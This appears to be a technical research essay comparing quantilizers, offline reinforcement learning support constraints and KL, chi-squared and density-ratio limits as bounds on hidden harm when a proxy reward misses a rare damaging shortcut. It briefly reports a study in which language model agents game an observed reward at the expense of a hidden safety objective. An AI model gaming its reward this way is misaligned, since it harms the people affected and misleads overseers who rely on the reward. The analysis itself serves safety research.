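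In the second row, an adversary can assign the maximum harm c to every action in the top tenth and offset it with a large benefit on the ordinary method, which the quantilizer never uses. The quantilizer then loses c, as a policy that always takes the shortcut could, but it gets a proxy reward of only 0.80, compared with 1.0 for the shortcut. Carey proves that no policy can have a better guarantee than the better of the two in the table. If hidden harm and proxy reward are on the same scale, always taking the best-scoring action has the better guarantee in the running example when c exceeds k by less than 0.47, the gap between the highest and average rewards.

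In the third row, any departure from D, however small, breaks the guarantee. A policy that differs from D must take at least one action more often than D does and another less often. An adversary can assign harm to the first action and benefit to the second, in amounts that leave the demonstrators' average loss unchanged while the policy's expected loss grows without limit.

These results show that the cap is one-sided, meaning it limits how much more often a policy may take an action but allows the policy to stop taking it. This freedom is useful when hidden effects are only harmful. Designers who learned that the shortcut was dangerous could remove it, which would raise the other two methods' ratios only to 1/0.999, or about 1.001. In general, dropping actions with a combined probability of p requires a cap of at least 1/(1 − p), so removing a rare bad action requires a cap only slightly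 above 1. Even when demonstrators choose at random from ten actions, a cap of 10 allows a policy that always takes the best one. Kumar and colleagues objected to constraints that force a policy to copy such randomness, and their objection doesn't apply to a cap of this size.

When hidden effects can be good, the same freedom is dangerous, because the policy may drop an action whose benefits had been offsetting harm elsewhere. Adding a lower limit on the density ratio would not restore the guarantee in the table's third row, since a policy with both limits can still differ from D. The guarantee does hold under the stronger assumption that the demonstrators' average harm is at most k before subtracting any benefits. The original proof then applies to the harm alone, and the quantilizer's expected harm is at most k/q. The quantilizer can also lose the benefits the demonstrators produced, but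 this loss is at most their average benefit. In the tidy-workspace example, the average harm before subtracting benefits is 10, not 1, so the bound is correctly 100.

Designers therefore have to ask whether the demonstrators did little harm or whether large harms and benefits canceled out. MIRI lists the second situation among the quantilizer's weaknesses, noting that it performs poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey thinks that unlimited effects in both directions are the apt model for a fully general, autonomous system, because its actions could have complex effects far into the future. Carey considers the one-sided model more plausible for narrower tasks, if three conditions hold:

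- doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator is enough;
- everything important appears in either the reward or the demonstrations;
- the system doesn't make rare but enormous benefits less frequent.

### Demonstrators who game the reward

A bound that multiplies the demonstrators' cost is useful only if that cost is small. If one in ten demonstrators took the shortcut instead of one in a thousand, their average hidden cost would be 100. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then always take the shortcut, at a cost of 1,000. The bound would still hold, since 10 × 100 = 1,000, but it would not rule out this behavior.

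This can happen when the demonstrators have their own reasons to pursue the proxy reward. In the discussion below *When to use quantilization*, one commenter considers teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Choosing a teacher at random from those with high scores works if few of them teach to the test. The reply is that nobody has given a game-theoretic argument for expecting so few, and that all the teachers might exploit the scores as much as they can. The same doubt applies to robot operators who earn a bonus for speed and provide the demonstrations for a policy that designers also score on speed.

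When a language model provides its own demonstrations, the average hidden cost of D may also be high before anyone selects the best-scoring outputs. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests models in controlled environments that have both an observed reward and a hidden safety objective. Without any training on the task, frontier models systematically earned high observed rewards and did worse on the hidden objective. Some of the behavior that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task.

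In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) derive a related condition for agents that see a false reward in some states, such as a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. They measure a policy by its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy. If the false rewards can be anything, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy, so some assumption is unavoidable. They assume a limit on the number of corrupt states and find that an agent based on quantilization may be more robust when high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. The running example meets this condition because the careful method is 99 times as common as the shortcut.

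### Costs that change with the policy

The proof uses the same cost function c for the demonstrators and the policy, so it assumes that an action does as much harm when the policy takes it as when a demonstrator does. The bound covers every non-negative cost function, so it still holds if an adversary studies the policy before choosing c.

Suppose the shortcut overheats a motor that needs a few hundred attempts to cool down. The demonstrators take the shortcut once in a thousand attempts, so the motor nearly always has time to cool, and the average hidden cost is close to zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it once in a hundred attempts and may burn out the motor. The bound on its expected cost is ten times the demonstrators' average, which is still close to zero, so the bound doesn't reflect this risk. The harm depends on how often the quantilizer takes the shortcut, which a cost assigned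 to single actions cannot express.

Other people's reactions can have the same effect. A trader's occasional unusual sale may not affect the market, but if a program makes such sales ten times as often, other traders may start to copy them. When costs build up over a series of decisions, the whole series has to be treated as one action, and its density ratio can be far larger than that of any single step.

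### Carey's experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers trained on human demonstrations in the three environments mentioned earlier, which are modified versions of standard simulations.

| Environment | Recordings | Proxy reward | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish line quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Staying up and moving forward |
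| Video Pinball | 380 | In-game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball |

Carey played all the Mountain Car games. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, Carey and a student volunteer made the recordings in about four hours, using six keys to control three joints. The paper's counts for the two players, 1,462 and 2,273, add up to 3,735, but it reports a total of 3,835. The Video Pinball recordings came from an existing dataset of people playing Atari games.

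To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the recordings by proxy reward and trained a network to clone the top fraction q. This treats a whole way of playing the game as a single action. Carey compared the quantilizer with a network that cloned all the recordings and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy reward. The paper reports results for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, each averaged over five training runs, although its description of the method gives a range of only 0.125 to 0.5.

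In Mountain Car the reinforcement learning agent stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish line, and in Hopper it leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers had better true performance than the reinforcement learning agents in all three environments.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the network trained on everything, while larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract states that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is true of the reinforcement learning agents but not of imitation.

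Contrary to what the theory suggests, quantilization worked best in Hopper. Of the three environments, the guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, because the hidden effect there is a penalty and never a benefit. In the other two it can be either, without limit. Carey explains the Hopper result by noting that the human players who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so selecting for lean happened to select better demonstrations. The result is therefore better evidence about that proxy reward than about the cost bound.

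The failures are not strong evidence against the bound either. The bound allows a quantilizer to do worse than the demonstrators, as long as its hidden cost stays within 1/q times theirs. In Video Pinball, lowering q did not clearly raise the proxy reward, so the trained networks were probably poor approximations of the intended quantilizers. Carey notes that such error could arise because the network learns from a sample of D rather than D itself, or because it only approximates the policy it should imitate. The sample was also very small at low q. The top 1% amounts to about 38 recordings in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball.

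Carey also mentions that Mishra and colleagues (2017) had earlier and independently used the same idea to plan a robot's movements with a learned model of its surroundings. The proxy reward was the result the model predicted, and the hidden cost was the model's error, which tends to be largest for unfamiliar plans.

Later tests of quantilizers are scarce. The December 2024 version of the forum reference page *Quantilization* still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design that someone could build.

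## What a support constraint does and does not guarantee

Keeping a policy within the support of D is not enough to limit hidden costs, because the always-shortcut policy stays within it. However, researchers use the name "support constraint" for at least four rules, which differ in how often they let a policy take a rare action. Designers might hope to use one of the many working offline reinforcement learning algorithms meant to keep a policy within the support, since few people have built quantilizers.

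### Four rules with the same name

Under strict support, the policy may take any action with D(a) > 0. *The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds this rule into an algorithm called InAC (in-sample actor-critic). InAC's ideal policy gives each supported action a probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where τ is a temperature, and gives every other action zero. (In longer tasks, the action's estimated value replaces the reward r.) Exponential weighting uses the same formula with an extra factor of D(a).

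InAC removes that factor by dividing each recording's weight by an estimate of D(a). In the running example's 1,000 recordings, it divides the weight of each ordinary recording by 0.90, each careful one by 0.099 and the single shortcut by 0.001. The three methods then each have a total weight of 1,000 before the rewards change the weights. Xiao and colleagues want this because they expect algorithms that depend on D's probabilities to do badly when the demonstrators mostly chose poor actions.

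A thresholded support allows only actions with D(a) > ε. Kumar and colleagues use this definition in the theory behind their algorithm, BEAR. Since D is unknown, BEAR uses an indirect test, which limits the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between a few actions drawn from the policy and a few drawn from the data. MMD compares how similar actions are across the two samples with how similar they are within each. Kumar and colleagues found that, with so few actions, the MMD is about the same as if D were uniform over its support, so the test mainly detects actions outside the support. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) objects that the justification for this approximation is largely empirical, and reports that BEAR was numerically unstable on some narrow datasets.

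Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply the threshold more directly. They estimate D(a) with a diffusion model and give every action above the threshold the same fixed bonus, regardless of its probability under D. This amounts to a fixed penalty on every action below the threshold.

A limit on the average log-density is looser than a limit that applies in every state. In *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) start from the requirement that log D(a) exceed log ε in every state. They consider this impractical because there may be infinitely many states, so their algorithm, SPOT, requires only that the average over the recorded states exceed log ε. SPOT trains a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in a given state, to maximize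 the estimated value plus λ·log D(a). A larger λ makes the constraint stricter.

The remaining rule restricts the policy to sampled actions. In the simplest version of batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), from Fujimoto and colleagues, the learner considers only actions recorded in the current state. This version works only with a small number of states and actions. For continuous actions, BCQ trains a generative model on the recordings, draws ten candidate actions from it, adjusts each by at most Φ, and takes the one with the highest estimated value.

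Mao and colleagues' algorithm ANQ (adaptive neighborhood-constrained Q-learning) relaxes the restriction to recorded actions by also allowing actions near them. The search radius around each recorded action is ε·exp(−αA), where A is the action's advantage and α sets how strongly the radius depends on it. The radius is therefore larger around poor actions than around good ones. They prove that, with a fixed radius and enough recordings, the neighborhoods together match the support to within that radius.

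Authors also disagree about which algorithms count as support constraints. Mao and colleagues list BCQ as one, while Kumar and colleagues describe it as implicitly keeping the policy close to D's probabilities, which they consider too restrictive.

### The case for support over density

Kumar and colleagues prove a bound on how far a constrained learner can fall short of the best possible return. One part of the bound measures the return lost because the constraint excludes good policies, and the other measures errors in the value estimates. A looser constraint reduces the first but can increase the second. They restrict the support but leave the probabilities free, which they intend as a good compromise between the two.

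In each state, the theorem uses the largest error that any permitted policy could have. This is acceptable if errors are small for every supported action, which Kumar and colleagues consider a reasonable assumption for large neural networks. But better value estimates do not reduce the hidden damage that the shortcut does.

Kumar and colleagues' experiments support their view, as measured by the recorded reward. They replaced BEAR's MMD constraint with a limit on KL divergence and tested both on two simulated walking robots. The KL limit did well in some cases, such as on data from an optimal policy, but even after hand-tuning it did worse than MMD on data from a half-trained policy. With data from a random policy, BEAR consistently exceeded the average return of the data, while BCQ performed poorly.

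Singh and colleagues (2022) make a related argument in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*. Demonstrators can behave almost identically in some states and very differently in others. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but some merge onto a highway quickly and safely while many hesitate or merge dangerously. A limit that keeps the policy equally close to D everywhere is too loose at the light or too tight on the highway. Their method, ReDS, adapts conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of actions the policy favors and raises those of recorded actions. ReDS also lowers the values of actions that are common in the data but poor, which frees the policy to move away from them. It improved results on Atari games, navigation and manipulation from camera images.

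The traffic example also shows that a support constraint does not limit how often a policy takes a rare, dangerous action. Suppose one driver in a thousand runs the red light, one in five merges well, and the proxy reward is higher for shorter travel times. Running the light is within the support, so a policy may do it every time. A density-ratio cap of 10 would limit this to 1% of the time and still allow the policy to merge well every time, since that requires a ratio of only 5. A cap therefore provides much of the flexibility that Singh and colleagues want, without separate settings for different states.

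Mao and colleagues' theoretical argument against density constraints also shows that these constraints can limit harm. Their lemma states that if the KL divergence is at most 2ε, the policy's return exceeds the demonstrators' by at most 2·R_max·√ε/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest possible reward and γ discounts later rewards. The lemma holds for any reward function between 0 and R_max, so it also limits the increase in the hidden cost if that cost is bounded, with the largest possible cost in place of R_max. This limit can be weak. For a single decision (γ = 0) with costs of up to 1,000, a KL limit of 0.0002 still allows the expected cost to rise by 20.

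Mao and colleagues also compare the algorithms on D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The totals below cover 15 datasets of simulated walking and running and six of a four-legged robot navigating a maze. TD3+BC adds a cloning term to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The classification comes from Mao and colleagues.

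| Algorithm | Constraint | Locomotion total | Maze total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAR | Support | 581.7 | 142.0 |
| BCQ | Support | 968.0 | 142.8 |
| CQL | Density | 1,010.2 | 218.0 |
| TD3+BC | Density | 1,013.2 | 120.2 |
| IQL | Recorded actions | 1,033.1 | 392.4 |
| SPOT | Support | 1,139.9 | 359.6 |
| ANQ | Neighborhoods | 1,194.5 | 441.6 |

The type of constraint does not determine the score. Among the support methods, BEAR and BCQ have lower locomotion totals than both density methods, while SPOT has a higher one. Wu and colleagues also found that BEAR performed poorly and enforced only a loose constraint in practice, which they attribute to its indirect test.

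SPOT's advantage over TD3+BC depends on the quality of the data. On the three locomotion datasets from expert policies, SPOT scored 315.7 in total and TD3+BC scored 314.7. On the three from half-trained policies, SPOT scored 230.8 and TD3+BC scored 191.3. An algorithm gains more from being free to raise the probability of good actions when those actions are less common.

Mao and colleagues tested this by mixing expert data with random data in varying proportions. ANQ generally did better than CQL, IQL and SPOT, and its lead grew as the expert share fell. These mixed datasets resemble the running example, in which the best-scoring action is also rare. An algorithm scores well on the benchmark by finding such an action and using it often. Given the running example's data, the same algorithm could not distinguish the shortcut from an expert's action, because the recorded rewards look equally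 good. High benchmark scores on sparse expert data are therefore a reason for concern when the proxy reward is incomplete.

### Testing each rule against the cost bound

The table shows what each rule permits in the running example. The first four rows give the permitted policy with the highest average proxy reward. The last row describes BCQ choosing the best of ten candidates, assuming that its generative model reproduces D exactly and that BCQ does not adjust the candidates (Φ = 0).

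| Rule | Shortcut's probability | Average proxy reward | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict support | 100% | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| Thresholded support, ε = 0.01 | 0 | 0.80 | 10.1 |
| Average log-density of at least log 0.01 | 49.9% | 0.90 | 499 |
| Recorded actions only | 100% | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| Best of ten sampled actions | 1.0% | 0.70 | 10 |

A strict support constraint guarantees only that the expected cost is no higher than the largest cost of any supported action. That maximum could be 1,000 in the running example, or a million if the rarest action had a probability of one in a million, so the constraint has no fixed multiplier.

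InAC's policy is only slightly milder than always taking the shortcut. At τ = 0.1 it takes the shortcut 88% of the time, the careful method 12% and the ordinary method 0.6%. Raising the temperature helps little, because the policy approaches an even choice among the supported actions as τ grows, so the best-scoring of three actions always keeps a probability above one third. With exponential weighting, a high temperature instead brings the policy back to D.

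Thresholded support gives a cost bound when actions are discrete. No action can have a probability above 1, and every permitted action has D(a) > ε, so every density ratio is below 1/ε. Setting ε = 0.01 therefore keeps the cost multiplier below 100. In the running example, the rule excludes the shortcut, and the careful method is the best remaining action, with a ratio of only 10.1. A quantilizer with a cap of 100 would take the shortcut 10% of the time and get an average reward of 0.82, only slightly more than the 0.80 from thresholded support.

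The threshold's effect depends on how finely the designers divide the actions. If they record 20 equally common variants of the careful method as separate actions, each has a probability of about 0.005, so the threshold of 0.01 excludes them all and only the ordinary method remains. A density-ratio cap doesn't have this problem, because dividing an action divides its probability under the policy and under D by the same factor. If the demonstrators chose evenly among 1,000 actions, a threshold of 0.01 would exclude every action, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose among the ten best.

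For continuous actions, the threshold applies to a probability density, so its meaning depends on the units. A density of 0.01 per degree of steering angle is the same as 0.57 per radian. No threshold bounds the cost of a deterministic policy, because an adversary can put an enormous cost on a very narrow interval around the one angle the policy chooses without raising the demonstrators' average cost above k. SPOT and ANQ both produce deterministic policies, so neither has a cost bound.

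If a policy varies its actions, its density ratio to D can be bounded, and the bound depends on how spread out the policy is as well as on the threshold ε. If the policy's density is at most p and it stays where D's density exceeds ε, the ratio is less than p/ε. For example, a policy that steers uniformly at random within an interval of two degrees has a density of 0.5 per degree, so with ε = 0.01 per degree the ratio is below 50. If the interval is 0.2 degrees, the ratio is only guaranteed to be below 500.

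One might object that real damage rarely depends on such tiny differences in angle. If the hidden cost changes by at most L per degree, then around an angle with cost c, the cost is at least as large as a triangle of height c that reaches c/L degrees to each side. The triangle's area is c²/L, so if D's density is at least ε throughout that range, the demonstrators chose these angles often enough that their average cost is at least ε·c²/L. So c is at most √(kL/ε), which is 100 for k = 1, L = 100 and ε = 0.01. This can limit the cost of a deterministic policy, but the designers must know how quickly a cost they can't see could change.

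An average log-density limit is much weaker than a threshold with the same ε. In the running example, log D(a) is −0.11 for the ordinary method, −2.31 for the careful method and −6.91 for the shortcut. The limit is log 0.01 = −4.61. A policy that takes the shortcut with probability p and the careful method otherwise meets this limit as long as

6.91·p + 2.31·(1 − p) ≤ 4.61,

which allows p to be as high as 0.499. This is where the 49.9% in the table comes from. A policy that filled the rest of its choices with the ordinary method could take the shortcut up to 66% of the time and still meet the limit, though it would earn less proxy reward.

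For discrete actions, the rule as a whole allows any action a probability of at most log(1/ε)/log(1/D(a)). This cap falls slowly as the action gets rarer, while the density ratio rises quickly. If the shortcut were a thousand times rarer, the best-scoring policy under the limit would still take it 20% of the time, at a ratio of about 199,000. SPOT's policy is deterministic, so it would have to mix actions across states. If many states offered the same three methods, it could meet the limit by taking the shortcut in 49.9% of them and the careful method in the rest.

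In a single state, SPOT's penalty makes it choose the action with the highest value of r + λ·log D(a). In the running example, this is the shortcut for λ below 0.044, the careful method for λ between 0.044 and 0.136, and the ordinary method above that. SPOT's choice is always the most probable action under exponential weighting with β = λ, and in this sense SPOT resembles a KL penalty more than its name suggests. Exponential weighting therefore has the same threshold, making the shortcut more likely than the careful method once β falls below 0.044.

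Gao and colleagues criticize SPOT for this preference for common actions. They built a small grid task in which the demonstrators choose the right move less and less often as they approach the goal. SPOT did well where the right move was fairly common, but near the goal its penalty kept it choosing poor moves that were common in the data. Their own rule avoids this problem. On a one-legged hopping robot, with data from a half-trained policy, it scored 100.9 and SPOT scored 86.0. When rare actions may cause hidden harm, however, SPOT's preference for common actions gives some protection, although a designer would have to guess the right λ.

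A fixed penalty can also fail to enforce its threshold. With ε = 0.01, Gao and colleagues' objective would penalize the shortcut, but the shortcut earns 0.2 more than the careful method, so the policy still takes it if the penalty is smaller than 0.2.

### Recorded and sampled actions

Fujimoto and colleagues analyze the version of BCQ that considers only recorded actions. They prove that it converges to the best policy possible using only those actions if each action always has the same outcome and every recorded step leads to another recorded state or to the end of the task. This policy does at least as well as the demonstrators from any recorded state. A single recording of each action is enough, since a second would show the same outcome. This is very efficient when the reward is trustworthy, but in the running example it means that one recording of the shortcut leads the algorithm to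 take it every time.

A support constraint still bounds the expected cost, but the bound weakens as the dataset grows. Choosing the best recorded action in a state is the same as taking the best of n samples from D, where n is the number of recordings in that state. The algorithm can choose an action a only if it appears at least once, which has probability at most n·D(a). Averaged over the datasets the demonstrators might have produced, the algorithm's expected cost is therefore at most n times theirs. The shortcut has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 recordings, and it almost certainly appears in 10,000.

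The same argument gives a much better result for BCQ, which draws ten new candidates at every decision. The probability of choosing any action is therefore at most 10·D(a), however many recordings the model was trained on. The cost bound holds with a multiplier of 10 for both continuous and discrete actions. In the running example, BCQ would take the shortcut 1.0% of the time, the careful method 64% and the ordinary method 35%. As expected from Taylor's theorem, a quantilizer with the same cap earns more than BCQ (0.80 compared with 0.70), but both have the same guarantee.

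Fujimoto and colleagues chose this design to avoid extrapolation error and did not aim for a cost bound. The bound disappears when Φ is positive, because the adjustment could move many candidates to the same action, or to one that no demonstrator took. It also weakens as the number of candidates grows. Fujimoto and colleagues note that with very many candidates and a wide range of adjustment, BCQ approaches ordinary Q-learning over all actions. With one candidate and no adjustment, it behaves like plain cloning.

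ANQ lacks this protection. Its search starts from every recorded action, common or rare, and its final policy is deterministic. A single recorded shortcut is enough to let ANQ select similar shortcuts in the neighborhood around it.

### From matching probabilities to ignoring them

A formula from Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, connects several of these rules with exponential weighting. They look for the policy with the highest estimated value Q, plus a bonus for randomness with weight α, subject to a limit on the average log-density. The limit contributes a multiplier λ, as in SPOT. For a single state, the problem is to maximize

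Σ π(a)·Q(a) − α·Σ π(a)·ln π(a) + λ·Σ π(a)·ln D(a),

and the solution is

π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/α)·D(a)^(λ/α).

When λ = 0, the factor involving D equals 1 for every supported action, and the result is InAC's policy. When λ = α, the last two sums combine into −α times the KL divergence, and the result is exponential weighting at temperature α. Values in between mix the two. When λ is larger than α, the policy favors common actions more strongly than the demonstrators did. As λ grows very large, the exact solution approaches a policy that always takes the demonstrators' most common action rather than returning to D, although Han and colleagues describe very large values as a form of weighted behavioral cloning.

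Dividing the solution by D(a) gives the density ratio:

π(a)/D(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/α)·D(a)^(λ/α − 1).

When λ < α, the exponent on D(a) is negative, so the ratio grows without limit as an action gets rarer. When λ = α, the exponent is zero and rarity doesn't affect the ratio, as with exponential weighting. When λ > α, rarer actions get smaller ratios. The table shows the running example at α = 0.1, with the proxy reward as Q.

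| λ/α | Shortcut's probability | Largest density ratio | Average proxy reward | Shortcut's ratio if 1,000 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 876 | 0.97 | 876,000 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 392 | 0.85 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 4.9% | 49 | 0.72 | 51 |
| 1.5 | 0.3% | 4.3 | 0.63 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 2.0 | 0.56 | 0.0001 |

In the last two rows, the careful method has the largest ratio. The first row shows that strict support has a large downside even at a temperature that seems moderate under exponential weighting.

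Han and colleagues let the algorithm find λ during training. It raises λ when the policy's average log-density is below the limit and lowers λ when it is above. They prove that the average log-density of the exact solution never falls as λ rises, so each adjustment moves it in the intended direction. With the running example's rewards, α = 0.1 and a limit of log 0.01, the exact solution has λ ≈ 0.039, and the policy takes the shortcut about 52% of the time. An average limit that looks cautious can therefore lead the algorithm to a λ below α, where density ratios have no fixed bound, even if nobody chose a support constraint.

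### When staying within the support is enough

A support constraint is a good safeguard if every demonstrated action is acceptable. If designers know that no demonstrated action has a hidden cost above C, they can guarantee that any policy within the support has an expected cost of at most C, however often it takes each action. This bound can be tighter than the quantilizer's. If the demonstrators' average cost is 1 and the largest is 2, a support constraint guarantees an expected cost of at most 2, while a density-ratio cap of 10 alone guarantees only 10. The policy can also always take the action with the highest proxy reward in the support.

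Knowing the demonstrators' average cost is not enough, because the limit has to hold for every action. Designers could ensure this by having people review every demonstration, or by collecting the data under controls that prevent dangerous actions. If a review removed the shortcut from the data in the running example, a support-constrained policy would always use the careful method and do no damage. But if the reviewers missed that one recording, the policy might take the shortcut every time. With a density-ratio cap of 10, the policy would take the shortcut at most 1% of the time, even if the reviewers missed the recording.

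*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li et al., 2023) provides evidence that staying near the data can protect against a wrong reward. Li and colleagues trained offline algorithms on benchmark data after replacing the rewards with wrong ones, such as zero everywhere or the negative of the true reward. On many datasets, the policies still performed well and behaved safely. An ordinary reinforcement learner that maximized the negative of the true reward would be expected to do as badly as possible.

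Li and colleagues attribute this to both the algorithms and the data. Many offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning that they assign low values to actions and states that the data do not cover. A pessimistic agent therefore has an incentive to stay within the data's support for the whole task, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct. The data must also be biased in a helpful way. For example, if recording stops whenever a robot falls, long recordings can come only from robots that stayed upright, so an agent must stay upright to remain in familiar states.

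Their theorem states the second condition precisely for a class of rewards, which need not include the true one. For each reward in the class, every policy that stays within the support and scores well on that reward must also be nearly optimal and safe by the true standard. If the data meet this condition, an algorithm with the right kind of pessimism can learn a good policy from any reward in the class.

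The running example fails this condition. If the class includes the proxy reward, the best-scoring policy within the support is harmful because it always takes the shortcut. Pessimism does not help, because the data cover the shortcut. With a reward of zero everywhere, all three methods would tie, and the constraint would not favor the ordinary method over the shortcut.

The outcome could be different if the harm showed up in the data. Suppose the shortcut sometimes breaks the arm and puts the robot in a state that no recording continues from. A pessimistic agent might avoid the shortcut for that reason, even though the proxy reward ignores the damage. But if the demonstrators scrape the table and carry on as usual, the recording looks like any other successful attempt. Li and colleagues' result covers rare harmful demonstrations that end in such a state only if the algorithm treats the missing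 continuation as a serious loss. It doesn't cover harmful demonstrations that continue normally at all.

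## KL, chi-squared and density-ratio limits compared

When some demonstrated actions may be harmful, designers also have to limit how often the policy takes each action, usually with KL divergence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models, developers fit a reward model to people's judgments. They then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for KL divergence from the model they started with. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the penalty's main purpose as limiting the consequences of errors in the reward model, which include any harms the reward model misses.

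KL divergence, chi-squared divergence and the maximum density ratio all summarize the ratios π(a)/D(a), but they give different weight to the largest ones. What designers must know about the hidden cost before a limit guarantees anything therefore depends on which measure they limit.

### What each limit needs to know about the cost

If x(a) is the density ratio, the policy's expected hidden cost is Σ D(a)·x(a)·c(a). As in the quantilizer's proof, capping the ratio at M limits this cost to M·k, a bound that requires only the demonstrators' average cost, k.

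For chi-squared, subtract k from the expected cost. The average of x under D is 1, so

Σ π(a)·c(a) − k = Σ D(a)·(x(a) − 1)·(c(a) − k).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most the square root of the product of Σ D(a)·(x(a) − 1)², which is the chi-squared divergence, and Σ D(a)·(c(a) − k)², which is the variance of the cost under D. Designers therefore need to know the cost's variance as well as its average.

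The bound for KL comes from Donsker and Varadhan. Choose any number t > 0 and imagine a policy that gives each action a probability proportional to D(a)·exp(t·c(a)). The KL divergence of π from this imaginary policy cannot be negative. Writing it out and rearranging gives

Σ π(a)·c(a) ≤ (KL + ln Σ D(a)·exp(t·c(a))) / t.

The sum on the right is an exponential moment of the cost. It is finite only if extreme costs are exponentially rare among the demonstrators' actions. Designers who know this moment for every t can choose the t that gives the lowest bound.

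Knowing the largest possible cost C is also enough to bound the expected cost, as one might expect from Mao and colleagues' lemma. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that π and D assign to any set of actions differ by at most √(KL/2), so the expected cost is at most k + C·√(KL/2).

The last two columns of the table give each bound for two policies from the running example, exponential weighting at β = 0.1 and the quantilizer with q = 0.1. Their actual costs are 49 and 10. The cost has a variance of 999 and a maximum of 1,000.

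| Limit on | Needed besides the limit | Bound on expected cost | Exponential weighting | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum density ratio M | Average k | M·k | 49 | 10 |
| Chi-squared | Average and variance | k + √(χ² · variance) | 77 | 96 |
| KL | Exponential moments | (KL + ln Σ D·exp(t·c))/t | about 240 | about 430 |
| KL | Average and maximum C | k + C·√(KL/2) | about 740 | none below 1,000 |

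The designers in the example know only the average, so they could calculate only the first row. The variance and the exponential moments depend almost entirely on the shortcut, the rare, high-cost action that nobody has identified. The designers can't get these numbers from recordings either, because recordings don't measure the cost.

### Rare harms

A simple policy shows what can go wrong without this knowledge. It raises the probability of one harmful action from p to s and scales down all other actions in proportion. Its KL divergence is

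s·ln(s/p) + (1 − s)·ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)),

and no other policy that takes the harmful action with probability s has a smaller one. Suppose designers allow a KL divergence of 0.1 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural). This looks strict, since even the harmless half-and-half policy from the running example has a divergence of 0.52.

If p is 0.001, as for the shortcut, s can reach 0.037. The harmful action has a cost of 1,000, so the demonstrators' average cost is 1 and the policy's expected cost can reach about 37. Now suppose the action has a base probability of one in a million and a cost of a million, which keeps the demonstrators' average at 1. The same limit allows the policy to take the action 1.2% of the time, for an expected cost of about 11,900.

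The chi-squared divergence of this policy is (s − p)²/(p·(1 − p)). A limit of 1 allows s to reach p + √(p·(1 − p)), which is 0.033 for an action with a base probability of 0.001. The table shows the highest expected cost under each limit when the demonstrators' average cost is 1.

| Base probability of the harmful action | Its cost | KL at most 0.1 | Chi-squared at most 1 | Density ratio at most 10 |
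|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 2.6 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 | 33 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 11,900 | 1,001 | 10 |

From the second row to the third, the action becomes a thousand times rarer, and the highest cost rises by a factor of about 320 under the KL limit and about 30 under the chi-squared limit. Neither limit has a fixed multiplier that holds for every base distribution. For a particular D with finitely many actions, each limit has a multiplier, but it depends on the probability of the rarest action.

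In the first row, the KL and chi-squared limits give better guarantees than the cap. This matters to designers who know the largest possible cost C, because the worst case under either limit is then an action that costs C and has base probability k/C. For example, if no action can cost more than 10 and the average cost is 1, a KL limit of 0.1 guarantees an expected cost of at most 2.6. A KL limit is therefore a reasonable safeguard against frequent, moderate harms of known size, such as slightly worse phrasing or a few wasted seconds.

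### When the safer policy has the larger divergence

A limit on divergence can also exclude a safe policy and allow a more harmful one. In the running example, the two policies compare as follows.

| Policy | KL | Chi-squared | Maximum density ratio | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weighting, β = 0.1 | 1.10 | 5.8 | 49 | 49 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 2.30 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

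A KL limit of 1.5 or a chi-squared limit of 7 would allow exponential weighting and forbid the quantilizer, although exponential weighting does about five times as much damage. The quantilizer has a density ratio of 10 on every action it takes, so its KL divergence is ln 10 (about 2.3) and its chi-squared divergence is 9. Exponential weighting has a ratio of 49 on the shortcut, but it uses the ordinary method 30% of the time, at a ratio of 0.33. Both divergences average over the policy's actions, so they can stay under these limits despite the one large ratio.

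Designers could raise the KL limit to 2.30 to allow the quantilizer, but maximizing the proxy reward under this limit would instead produce exponential weighting at β ≈ 0.064. That policy has a proxy reward of 0.82, compared with 0.80 for the quantilizer, and takes the shortcut 18% of the time, at an expected cost of about 177.

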